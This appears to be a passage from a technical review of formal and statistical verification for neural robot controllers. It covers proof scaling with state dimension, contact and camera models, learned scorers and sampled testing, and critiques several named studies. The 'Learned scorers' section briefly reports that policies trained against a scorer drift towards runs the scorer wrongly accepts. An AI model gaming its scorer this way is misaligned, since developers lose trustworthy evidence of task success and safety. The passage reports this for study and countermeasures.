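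Three tools answered all 12 cersyve queries correctly in 2026, up from one in 2025. NeuralSAT went from four proofs to six, and PyRAT from two to five, but the problems did not get bigger. α,β-CROWN needed at most three seconds for each cersyve proof in 2026, so the benchmark is now too small to show where the tool would fail.

Marzari and colleagues compared tools on policies trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as cart-pole and Lunar Lander. Many tools performed similarly on the aircraft networks, but on these policies bound propagation consistently outpaced exact solvers as the number of queries grew. The queries concerned sensor noise around single decisions, so this finding supports using α,β-CROWN inside a test loop more than using it for proofs over whole state spaces. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for proofs about several steps and considered scale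 the main bottleneck for such proofs.

### How the number of boxes grows

Suppose a proof must divide a region into boxes a tenth as wide as the region in every direction. Six state variables would require 10⁶ boxes, and 12 would require 10¹². If a graphics processor could bound a million boxes per second, the six-variable proof would take one second and the 12-variable proof about 12 days. A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has about 36 state variables: six for the position and orientation of its body, six for the corresponding speeds, and an angle and a speed for each of its 12 joints. A proof for this robot would take about 3 × 10²² years.

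Ten slices per axis is a modest assumption. When Shi and colleagues trained a controller for the planar quadrotor, their program ended with 29 million boxes in six dimensions. A uniform grid with that many boxes would have between 17 and 18 slices per axis, and the same number of slices in 12 dimensions would make about 8 × 10¹⁴ boxes.

Even without splitting, some methods have a step that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The contraction proof for the ten-state quadrotor required checking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matrices. With 36 state variables, the same check would cover 2³⁶ matrices, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, each with 1,296 entries instead of 100. At a million matrices per second, this would take 19 hours. That might be acceptable once, at the end of training, but certified training has to repeat the check after every adjustment.

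The branch-and-bound method that Li and colleagues describe uses boxes of different sizes rather than a uniform grid. Large boxes are enough where the property holds by a wide margin, and the verifier rarely has to split a coordinate that has little effect on the bound. If only four of 12 variables affect the bound, cutting each of those four into ten slices gives 10,000 boxes, whereas cutting all 12 would give 10¹².

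An adaptive verifier can need far fewer boxes than a uniform grid. Suppose a property over a cube from −1 to 1 in each of n directions is close to failing only at the centre, where the boxes must be 1/64 wide. A uniform grid would need 128ⁿ boxes of that size. An adaptive verifier might instead use boxes 1/2 wide in the outer part of the cube, 1/4 wide once every coordinate is within 1/2 of the centre, and so on inwards. The six layers have at most 4ⁿ boxes each, so the total is roughly 6 × 4ⁿ.

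| State variables | Uniform grid | Adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 × 10¹² | 24,000 |
| 12 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 million |
| 36 | 7 × 10⁷⁵ | 3 × 10²² |

At a million boxes per second, the adaptive proof would take less than two minutes with 12 variables and about 900 million years with 36. Adaptive splitting makes the number of boxes grow much more slowly with each extra variable, but still exponentially.

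It also helps much less if the property is close to failing along a whole surface. This can happen with a barrier function, because the condition may hold only narrowly all along the edge of the safe set. If the surface is flat and runs across the entire cube, the verifier needs small boxes everywhere along it, at least 128ⁿ⁻¹ for n variables. That is 34 billion boxes with six variables. For any n, it is only 128 times fewer than the uniform grid has. If the property holds with no margin somewhere, splitting may never finish.

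### What better tools would buy

The first reason for optimism is that verification has become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per aircraft network to prove the property about a distant, slow intruder. α,β-CROWN now takes about two seconds per network, which is nearly 5,000 times faster, partly because of better hardware.

With ten slices per axis, a 5,000-fold speedup offsets the extra boxes from fewer than four additional state variables, compared with 12 when there are two slices per axis. Tighter bounds reduce the number of slices needed, so they matter more than speed. Going from ten slices to five cuts the number of boxes in 12 dimensions from 10¹² to about 240 million, a factor of 4,096. If a single box is enough, there is no exponential growth from splitting.

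Developers are tightening the bounds. α,β-CROWN can add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for every real input but rule out some of the impossible outputs in an over-approximation. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a box that the bounds have already settled and tightens the bounds on the rest. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the method cut both problem size and running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions. Certified training addresses the same problem by changing the controller.

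Decomposition could save even more, because it reduces the exponent. Suppose a separate proof could cover each leg of the four-legged robot together with the body. A leg has three joints and therefore six variables, and the body has 12, so each proof would involve 18 variables. With two slices per axis, the four proofs would need about a million boxes in total, compared with 7 × 10¹⁰ for the whole robot. But each proof has to allow for anything the other three legs might do. If it allows for a wide range of behavior, it can fail even if the robot is safe, and narrowing the range requires another proof that the legs stay within it.

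The same idea applies to teams of robots. Marzari and colleagues point out that if each robot acts only on its own observations, a tester can verify the policies separately and in parallel. They leave open the question of when individually safe policies make the whole team safe.

Developers may also be able to build better verifiers faster than before. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished second in the 2026 contest. It matched α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, on all three benchmarks in the table of results by tool. Those benchmarks use small systems, and vibecheck's results so far don't show that larger ones can be verified.

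The largest number of state variables in a system certified over a large region has grown slowly, from four in 2020 (Chang and colleagues) to eight in 2024 (Yang and colleagues) and ten in 2026 (Harapanahalli and colleagues). At that pace, about one variable per year, a system with 36 would not be certified until the early 2050s. Three studies with different aims make a weak trend, but they give no reason to think that full-size robots are close. Shen and Chou's tool handled 72 state variables, but it followed the runs from a given starting set and did not have to prove anything about a whole operating region.

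The policies are growing too, so a verifier that improves steadily could still fall further behind the ones developers want to deploy. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also appears to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

### Value functions in tens of dimensions

Another line of work reaches much larger systems by giving up the proof. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes a value function V for a given margin of safety ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle:

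V(x) = max over all controls of the smallest ℓ(x(t)) along the run from x.

If V(x) is positive, the robot can stay safe from x by choosing the right actions. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall, is driving towards it at 6 metres per second, and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. Its best choice is to brake fully, which stops it after 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 metres, so V is 10 − 6 = 4 metres.

Classical methods solve a differential equation for V on a grid. With 100 points per axis, the car's two variables need 10,000 points and six variables need 10¹², so these methods rarely go beyond five or six variables. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to represent V instead. It draws random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The method needs no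 grid, and researchers have since used learned value functions for systems with tens of state variables.

A network with a small error at the sampled states can still have a large error elsewhere and rate an unsafe state as safe. After training, researchers therefore draw random states from the set that the network rates as safe and simulate the robot from each one. If too many runs fail, they raise the value of V that a state needs to count as safe. If 1,379 such runs are all safe, the formula behind ε-ProVe gives 99.9 percent confidence that at least 99.5 percent of the set is safe, whether the robot has six state variables or 36.

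The remaining 0.5 percent can still extend across much of the region. In six dimensions, a box with the same proportions as the region and 0.5 percent of its volume is 41 percent as wide in each direction. In 36 dimensions, it is 86 percent as wide. The sampled guarantee takes no more work as the number of variables grows, but it does not rule out unsafe sets that span most of the region's width in every direction.

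The cersyve certificates are also learned value functions, and none of their proofs in the contest cover more than six state variables. The type of network does not seem to be the main obstacle to proofs with more. DeepReach uses sine functions in place of ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN can bound both sines and the derivatives that appear in the equation. But nobody has shown that it can do so over a large region in tens of dimensions.

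### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing benchmarks cannot show how proof time grows with the number of state variables, because the task, the network and the region change too. A better test would use one family of systems, such as robot arms with increasing numbers of joints, and keep the type of policy, the property and the relative width of the region the same. The joints should affect each other strongly enough that they cannot be verified separately.

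Such a test could be informative with fewer than 36 variables. Going from six to 18 would multiply proof time by 27 if it grows with the cube of the number of variables, and by 4,096 if it doubles with each additional variable. Since α,β-CROWN settles six-variable problems in seconds, a tester could measure the difference on one machine in a few hours. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future contests already include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

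Cubic growth up to 18 variables would be strong evidence for the optimists, and a proof for a four-legged robot over its normal range of movement would prove them right. Steady doubling would count against today's verifiers, but it would not rule out a better one, because the NP-completeness proof for verification concerns the hardest networks, not the ones robots use.

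## Can simulators with contacts or camera images be verified at all?

A closed-loop proof needs dynamics that the verifier can bound over a whole set of states. Contact forces and camera images are especially hard to bound because both can change abruptly after a small change in state. Most of the closed-loop proofs described so far concern systems with smooth equations of motion, such as drones, pendulums and spacecraft. A walking robot's feet hit the ground several times a second, so a proof for one would need more than a faster verifier.

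### What a physics engine does when a foot lands

MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in reinforcement learning, computes a robot's motion in short steps, by default 2 milliseconds long. In each step it looks for bodies that touch or overlap. It then has to find forces that push these bodies apart and resist sliding. The forces depend on each other, since pressing harder on one foot changes the load on the other three. MuJoCo therefore finds them all together by solving an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified form, it chooses the accelerations a that minimise

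½(a − a₀)ᵀM(a − a₀) + s(Ja − r).

Here a₀ is the acceleration without contact, M describes the robot's masses, J converts joint accelerations into accelerations at the contact points, and r is the acceleration that would push the bodies apart there. The function s penalises acceleration that falls short of r. An iterative solver improves a until further changes are negligible.

In the idealised case of rigid bodies, each foot of a walking robot can be off the ground, sticking or sliding, and each of these three modes has its own equations. Four feet have 3⁴ = 81 combinations of modes in one time step and more than 10¹⁹ possible sequences over ten steps. Most of these sequences never happen, but a proof has to rule them out.

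MuJoCo softens its contacts, which avoids a strict choice between modes but leaves forces that rise very steeply. Suppose a 1-kilogram foot is at height h relative to a floor that acts as an undamped spring, pushing back with a force of 50,000·ReLU(−h) newtons. The foot starts at rest, between 1 millimetre below the surface and 1 millimetre above it. Over the next 50 steps it bounces but stays within 2 millimetres of the surface. A tool that stores separate ranges for height and speed calculates that after these steps the foot could be anywhere from 5 centimetres below the floor to 2.3 metres above it, moving upwards at up to 86 metres per second. The tool calculates the lowest height as if the foot were falling freely, because some states in the range are above the floor, and then uses the spring force at that lowest height to calculate the greatest height.

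A verifier could still handle this single foot because the force is a ReLU, which can be split into two cases, touching and not touching, with linear motion in each. In a full simulator, these cases multiply across contacts and steps, and the forces come from a solver instead of a formula. A tool such as α,β-CROWN needs a fixed list of operations, but the numbers of contacts and solver iterations depend on the state. An engineer could replace the solver with the equations and inequalities its solution must satisfy, but for rigid contacts the verifier would again have to split each contact into cases.

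None of this makes a simulator hard to run, since each run starts from one state and gives one result. Some simulators can also be differentiated, which gives the slope of the result at that state and helps with training and falsification. But the slope doesn't show the effect of a contact that has not started. If the foot is 1 millimetre above the floor, the slope of the contact force is zero, and 1 millimetre lower it is −50,000 newtons per metre.

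### Replacing the contact solver

One way around the problem is to verify a simpler model and allow for its error. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes one such planner, RTD. Before the robot runs, RTD computes every state the robot could reach while following any of a family of simple planned paths, allowing for the controller's tracking error. The guarantee holds as long as the real error stays within the assumed limit. A similar model of a walking robot might assume that the feet never slip, in which case the proof would not cover a slip.

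Another option is to fit a neural network to the simulator and verify the network instead. Wu and colleagues used ReLU networks as dynamics models, and Shen and Chou did something similar for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, a task that depends entirely on contact. But the proof covers the simulator only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the simulator.

More training cannot make the error of a ReLU network that imitates the simulator arbitrarily small near a contact. Suppose a foot comes down at 1 metre per second and the simulator stops it within one step if it touches the floor. If two states are almost identical but the foot just touches the floor in one and just misses it in the other, the next speeds are 0 and 1 metre per second. The network is continuous, so it must give nearly the same output for both states, and its error on at least one of them is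 about 0.5 metres per second or more. If the verifier allows for an error of 0.5 in either direction at every step, the range of possible speeds widens by 1 metre per second per step. Even if the dynamics shrink the range by a tenth per step, its width settles at 10 metres per second. Softer contacts reduce the jump. An error bound that is large only near the floor would help further, but the verifier would then have to determine which states are near the floor.

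Sampling the error is easier, but a guarantee like ε-ProVe's can leave out 0.5 percent of states. Touchdown states make up a small part of the state space, so the states with the largest errors could easily be in that 0.5 percent.

The third option is to train a certificate on simulated runs and check it at the states those runs visit, which requires no model that a verifier can analyze. Manganaris and colleagues warn that such a certificate may not be valid, because the training loss may not enforce the conditions across the whole state space, or because the chosen type of network may be unable to represent a valid certificate. Wan and colleagues give an example in which a research group derived a barrier function from a policy's value function. The theory guarantees safety for the exact value function, but the group used a neural approximation and did not verify that it met the barrier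 conditions.

### What "certified" means in ContractionPPO

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) took the third route in *ContractionPPO*, where a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to do a handstand on a moving platform. They describe the resulting control as certifiably stable. Their certificate is a contraction metric, the kind of function Harapanahalli and colleagues used to prove that nearby runs of a quadrotor approach each other.

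The policy, trained with PPO, receives the joint positions and outputs target positions, which a simple feedback controller turns into motor torques. A second network computes the metric M(x) from the full simulated state, including the position and velocity of the body. If e is the difference between the actual and the desired state, V = eᵀMe should shrink at a rate α. Training penalises the networks at any sampled state where V does not fall fast enough. Training took about two hours with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel.

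The penalty applies only to states that the simulated robots visit, and it tests a single direction, e, at each one. Contraction requires the inequality to hold in every direction, and no verifier checks the other states and directions.

A theorem is supposed to close this gap. Zinage and colleagues add up bounds on how strongly the dynamics, the policy and the metric can act or change. Some of these bounds are Lipschitz constants, which they control by constraining the network weights. According to the theorem, the system is contracting if the total, C, is less than α.

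A sign error in the theorem invalidates this conclusion. The contraction inequality contains the term +αM, so a faster rate α should be harder to prove. The proof keeps +α until its last step, where it changes to −α and makes a faster rate easier to prove. For example, two runs of the system dx/dt = x always move apart, so the system is not contracting. With M = 1, C is 2, so the theorem's condition holds for α = 3, but the contraction inequality would require 2 + 3 ≤ 0.

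Correcting the sign turns the condition into C + α < 0, which can never hold because C is a sum of magnitudes. The deeper problem is that magnitudes don't show whether a force pushes the robot back into position or away from it, a distinction that a working theorem would have to keep.

Verification would also have to deal with contact. Zinage and colleagues assume smooth dynamics, which may be reasonable while the supporting feet stay planted but not when one slips or lifts off. They also assume the robot never leaves the region explored in training, and they give no values for the limits that make up C. In their paper, "certified" therefore means that training penalised violations at sampled states.

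The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. In 2,500 test episodes on a moving platform, the results table shows no failures for the new method, compared with 20 percent for RMA, a method that adapts to changing conditions, and 99 percent for ordinary PPO. The accompanying text instead gives average failure rates of 10, 38 and 89 percent, with no explanation for the difference. The method failed in every episode when a fixed metric replaced the learned one, so learning the metric probably helped the training. On hardware, the robot held its handstand inside a circle of radius 0.8 metres in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although it had never trained in such winds.

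If the table is right, 2,500 episodes without a failure give 99.9 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.28 percent for episodes drawn in the same way. This bound is useful, but it comes from counting runs and would be just as strong without a contraction metric.

### A neural network in place of the camera

There is no formula for what a real camera will record, so researchers who verify image-based controllers train a network to produce the images.

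The standard example is the aircraft-taxiing study mentioned earlier, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Its generator produces an image from the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two hidden variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. A second network estimates the aircraft's state from the image, and a simple rule sets the steering. Together they form a function with four inputs, and a verifier can bound its output over each of 128 × 128 cells of starting states.

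The method required heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced the images from 200-by-360 colour pictures to 8-by-16 grey ones, or from 216,000 values to 128. It also replaced the original image generator, which had learned from flight simulator images, with a smaller network trained to imitate it. The proof therefore applies to an approximation of the generator, which itself only approximates the simulator's camera images.

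The proof also does not cover anything the generator never learned to produce, such as glare or wet tarmac. The hidden variables have no physical meaning, so when the verifier checks values from −0.8 to 0.8, nobody can say what range of weather or lighting this represents.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) address the second problem in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. The images their model produces depend only on the state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a proof covers a known set of conditions. They tested it on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, using 32-by-32 images from a driving simulator. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and the proof divides these starting states into 10,000 cells.

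| Study and image model | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failing run | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey images, older generator | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey images, same generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images, new model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The failing cells are weak evidence about the controller. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop in time from about 32 percent of the starting states. This accounts for most of the 35 percent of cells with failing runs. Reasoning backwards from a collision settled 3,774 cells and produced most of the progress on grey images. The team had so far analysed only three of the undecided colour cells.

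Akinwande and colleagues completely solved only the version with the least faithful images. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the older grey generator scored 0.449 against held-out simulator frames, compared with 0.823 for the new colour model. The older generator roughly matched the scene's overall brightness but lost its structure. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either model to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested the colour model only on simulated images.

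The main result also comes from a modified system. The original colour benchmark estimates distance with an attention network, which compares parts of the image with each other, while the main result uses a simpler convolutional network. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original-sized attention network. The convolutional network was easier to verify but less accurate, with distance estimates off by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for the attention network.

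### Certified rendering

Graphics software calculates an image using a known formula. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the images this formula can produce across all camera positions in a given range. Its scenes are Gaussian splats, which represent a place as hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. The renderer projects each blob onto the image and blends the colours, with nearer blobs covering farther ones.

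The blending is difficult because the order of the blobs can change as the camera moves. If a verifier sorts them by distance and allows for every possible order, several differently coloured blobs may all count as the front one, and the upper bound moves towards white. Li, Ji and colleagues avoid sorting by checking, for each pair of blobs, whether one covers the other. In a scene with three blobs, their method lowered the upper bound on one pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value in sampled images was 0.574.

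Larger scenes give much looser bounds. For a toy bulldozer and a camera shift of 10 centimetres, the average gap between the lower and upper colour of a pixel was 0.85, compared with 0.31 in sampled images. At a gap of 1.73, the bounds would exclude no colour. Computing the bounds took 45 minutes for one range of positions at 80 by 80 pixels, so 10,000 cells would take about 312 days on the same machine. In an airport scene, a rotation of about 0.06 degrees produced an average gap 20 times the sampled one. Retraining a scene without long, thin blobs tightened the bounds, much as certified training does for controllers.

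These bounds are sound for the splat scene but not for the real place it depicts. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the error of rendered colours, which could help relate the scene to the place, although only for a randomly drawn case. Li, Ji and colleagues left closed-loop verification for later work.

After bounding the image, the verifier must still prove something about the network that reads it. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 verification contest tests this second step. Its networks classify indoor objects in 32-by-56 colour images. Ladner and colleagues describe the camera as either moving along one axis, by amounts such as 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre), or turning about another, by amounts such as 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees.

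The way the benchmark poses the query probably explains part of this. The camera can move in only one way, so a single number determines each real image. But the query gives each of the 5,376 pixel values a lower and upper limit and lets them vary independently. At the edge of an object, a tiny movement can also switch a pixel from one surface to another, so its range has to include both colours, just as the bounds for a foot near the floor must cover both contact and no contact. However, the researchers who proposed the benchmark chose these movements, which are not necessarily the largest that a verifier could handle.

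Practical tests move the camera much farther than one MetaRoom query covers. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) shifts the camera of robot arms by up to 12 centimetres and rotates it by up to 12 degrees. Covering 12 centimetres in either direction along one axis would take 12,000 queries of the size used in MetaRoom, which is feasible. Covering the full range along all three axes and in all three rotations would take about 2 × 10²⁶ queries.

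In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that controls a robot arm using a camera that may have shifted slightly. A large network condenses the image into a few numbers, and a small network turns these into actions. They bounded the changes in these numbers rather than in the image. They measured how far camera shifts move the numbers in 180 held-out states, drew a box that covers 95 percent of these changes, and trained the small network to keep its actions close together throughout the box.

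Huang and colleagues ran the trained policy with randomly shifted cameras and used conformal prediction to bound how far its actions change. The reported guarantee therefore comes from sampling and does not depend on the box, although bound propagation helped to train a steadier policy. It limits the change in the robot's commands under a random camera shift, but it does not rule out a collision.

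### Policies with memory and policies that follow instructions

For a policy with memory, the tester also has to specify which memories a real run could produce. Suppose a policy stores the nearest and farthest obstacle distances so far. If the tester only gives each number its own range, this can allow impossible memories, such as a nearest distance of 3 metres and a farthest distance of 1 metre, and the verifier may return one of these as a counterexample. The tester can rule them out by requiring the first number to be no larger than the second, but nobody knows the corresponding rules for a memory learned in training.

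Marzari and colleagues describe two existing approaches. One replaces the policy's memory with a finite set of states, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the memory. The other follows the policy and its environment from the start of the run, which requires known dynamics and again accumulates error, as in reachability analysis. Transformers are even harder to verify because they can look back over histories of varying length. Their attention layers also multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, and these operations are harder to bound tightly than a ReLU.

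Vision-language-action policies combine most of these difficulties. They take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output the robot's movements, often using transformers with billions of parameters. α,β-CROWN supports transformers. Manganaris and colleagues mention early work on verifying transformers, but note that many current tools handle only feedforward networks of shallow or moderate depth.

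Size is one obstacle to verification. Another is that somebody has to write the instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", as a mathematical property. In simulation, a program can read the cup's position and check whether it is on the shelf. A real robot has to estimate that position from images, so checking the property requires another network, which can also be wrong.

It may be easier to verify a small safety layer around the policy. Wan and colleagues describe such a layer for a robot arm that works near a person. It allows a movement only if the arm can stop before the person could enter its range, and otherwise halts the arm. This works for a policy of any size because the layer checks the movement, not the network. It requires reliable limits on how fast the person and the arm can move, and it cannot verify that the robot is doing its job.

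### Learned scorers

To find out whether a large policy does its job, developers usually have to score its runs. Wan and colleagues call any program or person that does this scoring a "verifier", but most of these verifiers don't provide a proof. A person can watch the run, a rule can check the final state in a simulator, or a neural network can score a video. Some methods use the policy's own uncertainty as the score. The cheaper and faster methods generally give weaker evidence that the robot completed the task.

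Learned scorers make mistakes that a person would not. Wan and colleagues cite tests in which leading vision-language models scored a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. In another test, one scorer's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded runs and runs generated by a video model.

A high success score is also poor evidence of safety. A robot can put the cup on the shelf after knocking over a glass, and a run judged only by the cup's final position will still count as a success. Wan and colleagues found that, in benchmarks that check safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

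These errors matter more when a developer trains a policy to raise its score, because training pushes the policy towards runs that the scorer wrongly accepts. A conformal guarantee on the scorer can also fail, because the new runs no longer come from the distribution used to calibrate it. Wan and colleagues suggest judging the policy before and after training with a second group of scorers not used in training. If the training score rises by 20 points and the second group's score rises by 5, at most a quarter of the improvement has independent support. Wan and colleagues found no shared robotics benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit a scorer.

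## Does a proof about a model say more about the robot than sampled runs?

Sampled runs are the only evidence about a policy when no verifier can handle the simulator, as is the case with most contact simulators. For a pendulum or a drone, an engineer can often get both a proof and many runs, and has to decide how much to infer from each about the physical machine.

### What clean runs can rule out

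If a policy fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, so n successful runs with no failures show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Three hundred such runs give an upper bound of 1 percent. A bound of one in a million takes about three million runs, and a physical robot that needs 20 seconds per run would have to operate nonstop for almost two years. If the developer retrains the policy, the runs must be repeated.

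*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that decides one at-fault crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. Its cars must have less than one such crash per 100 million miles, and showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million test miles without one.

The 3/n limit also holds only for runs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose a drone's distance x from its planned path follows x⁺ = 0.9x + w, where w is the wind's push during one step, at most 0.12 in either direction. There is a wall at x = 1. If the wind changes at random from step to step, the pushes mostly cancel, and the drone stays within about 0.32 of its path 95 percent of the time. A million test runs of 50 steps would very probably contain no collision. But a steady wind of 0.12 pushes the drone towards x = 1.2, and the drone hits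 the wall after 18 steps.

A proof has to cover the steady wind, because each push is within the stated limit. The attempt to prove safety would therefore fail and expose the problem. A tester would find the problem only if they thought to include steady winds in the test runs.

### The allowance for model error

The number w can also stand for model error, the difference between the next state the model predicts and the one the robot reaches. If this error never exceeds d, a drone that starts within 10d of its path stays within 10d, since 0.9 × 10d + d = 10d. The safety proof succeeds for any d below 0.1. If the real error reaches 0.12, the proof is still valid for the model but no longer applies to the drone. The drone may still be safe, as it is in changeable wind, but the proof doesn't estimate the risk.

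Other proofs need a similar allowance. In reachability analysis, an error of up to d in either direction adds 2d to the width of the computed set at every step, and this extra width compounds like any other approximation error. For a certificate V with Lipschitz constant L_V, the value of V at the model's predicted next state has to fall by an extra L_V·d at each step.

The allowance also restricts what the robot may do. The earlier rule for a car near a wall was p + Tv > 0, where p is the distance, v the velocity and T the longest time between decisions. If the real velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to e, the rule becomes p + T(v − e) > 0. With T = 0.5 seconds and e = 0.1 metres per second, the controller must command the car to drive away whenever the car is within 5 centimetres of the wall.

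Somebody has to find d, usually by measuring the robot, and the 3/n rule applies to those measurements too. Suppose the robot makes 50 decisions per second, so a 20-second run has 1,000 steps. If the chance of exceeding d anywhere in a run must stay below one in a million, dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of one in a billion per step. Showing this from samples alone would take three billion steps, which is the same two years of operation as three million complete runs.

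A proof therefore saves robot time only if the limit on the error comes from something other than a count of clean samples. Sometimes it can come from physics, such as the maximum thrust of a motor. The same measurements can also be used for many policies if they cover the states and actions those policies use. A tester can then check a retrained policy with just a new proof instead of repeating all the runs.

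The case for sampling is that runs of the physical robot include friction, delays and worn parts without anyone having to model them. For example, shiny surfaces led to unsafe runs of Ivanov and colleagues' racing car, even with networks that had a safety proof, because the lidar model left those surfaces out.

Real runs can also reveal failures that the specification does not cover. One specification in Manganaris and colleagues requires a robot to keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. A robot that satisfies all of this may still block the corridor. A person watching the runs would notice, but a verifier would not detect the problem because the specification has no rule about the corridor.

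These advantages mostly disappear when the runs take place in a simulator. A simulator can be more detailed than the equations in a proof, but the value of failure-free runs as evidence about the robot still depends on how closely the simulator matches it. For example, the navigation policy of He and colleagues collided far more often on hardware than in simulation.

### Finding failures faster than chance

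A tester can choose which runs to try instead of drawing them at random. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether a policy would fail. A good policy fails too rarely to provide training data for this network, so they used runs from earlier in the policy's training, when it failed more often. To search for a failure, their program draws 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails.

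They tested the method on a racing simulator, where failure means hitting a wall, and on a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. The first four rows of the table give results for the median of five trained policies.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
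| Time to find a failure, guided search with training of the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The median reduction in the number of runs was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid when the time to train the predictor is included. A random test of the humanoid would need about 330,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more runs than the policy's whole training took.

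The last two rows concern a harder task, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence. The program picks risky starting conditions more often than they occur in reality, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose risky starts make up 1 percent of all starts but half of the test runs. They are then 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure among them counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being picked.

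Guided search loses its speed advantage when no run fails. If 10,000 runs split evenly between risky and ordinary starts all succeed, only 5,000 of them tested the ordinary starts, which could still fail up to 0.06 percent of the time. Ten thousand plain random runs would have lowered that limit to 0.03 percent. Guided search is therefore much better at showing that a policy is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. It also depends on the final policy failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures.

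Later work extended the idea to traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary test driving.

### Statistical verification on real hardware

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) compared a controller proved safe with policies tested by sampling, on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor. They began with a linear controller and an ellipsoid of starting states for which a Lyapunov function proves it safe. They then trained a neural policy for the same region and tested it in simulation from random starts. They added any run that broke a limit or earned too little reward to the training set and resumed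 training. Once a policy passed, they enlarged the ellipsoid along one axis and repeated the procedure.

A policy passed if the test showed with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of runs would fail. Curcio and colleagues do not state how many runs this took, but 459 runs without a failure would be enough for a test of fixed size. The 99 percent applies to each test separately, and the program retrains and tests again after every failure, so a bad policy could eventually pass by luck. One large fresh test of the finished policy would remove this doubt with little extra work.

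The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of the proven region for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. Both regions became about 1.57 times as wide in each direction, and the volume ratios differ because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has 12. Four policies trained by ordinary or safety-constrained reinforcement learning all failed the test even on the smaller region, with failure rates from 2.6 to 13.7 percent on the cart-pole and from 5.3 to 47.6 percent on the quadrotor.

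Curcio and colleagues tested the linear controller and two neural policies on hardware. One of the neural policies had been trained with random noise in its observations and actions. All three controllers completed the cart-pole tests. The linear controller took more than 900 of the 1,000 steps to settle in five of six tests, while the policy trained with noise took 58 to 86. On the quadrotor, all three flew a course of waypoints in still air. When a powerful fan blew across the cage, both neural policies finished the course, but the linear controller failed.

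The proof assumed that the linear model was exact, which amounts to setting d to zero. The experiment therefore shows only that a proof without a realistic allowance for wind is a poor guide to hardware. A proof with such an allowance might have covered a much smaller region or failed altogether, and either result would have warned the engineers.

In the same study, sampling also failed to predict how some policies would perform in a different simulator. Policies from the first stage of training had passed the statistical test on the original region, with a failure rate of at most 1 percent. Both first-stage quadrotor policies then failed in Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, where the linear controller completed the course. The first-stage cart-pole policy trained without noise could not stabilise the pole.

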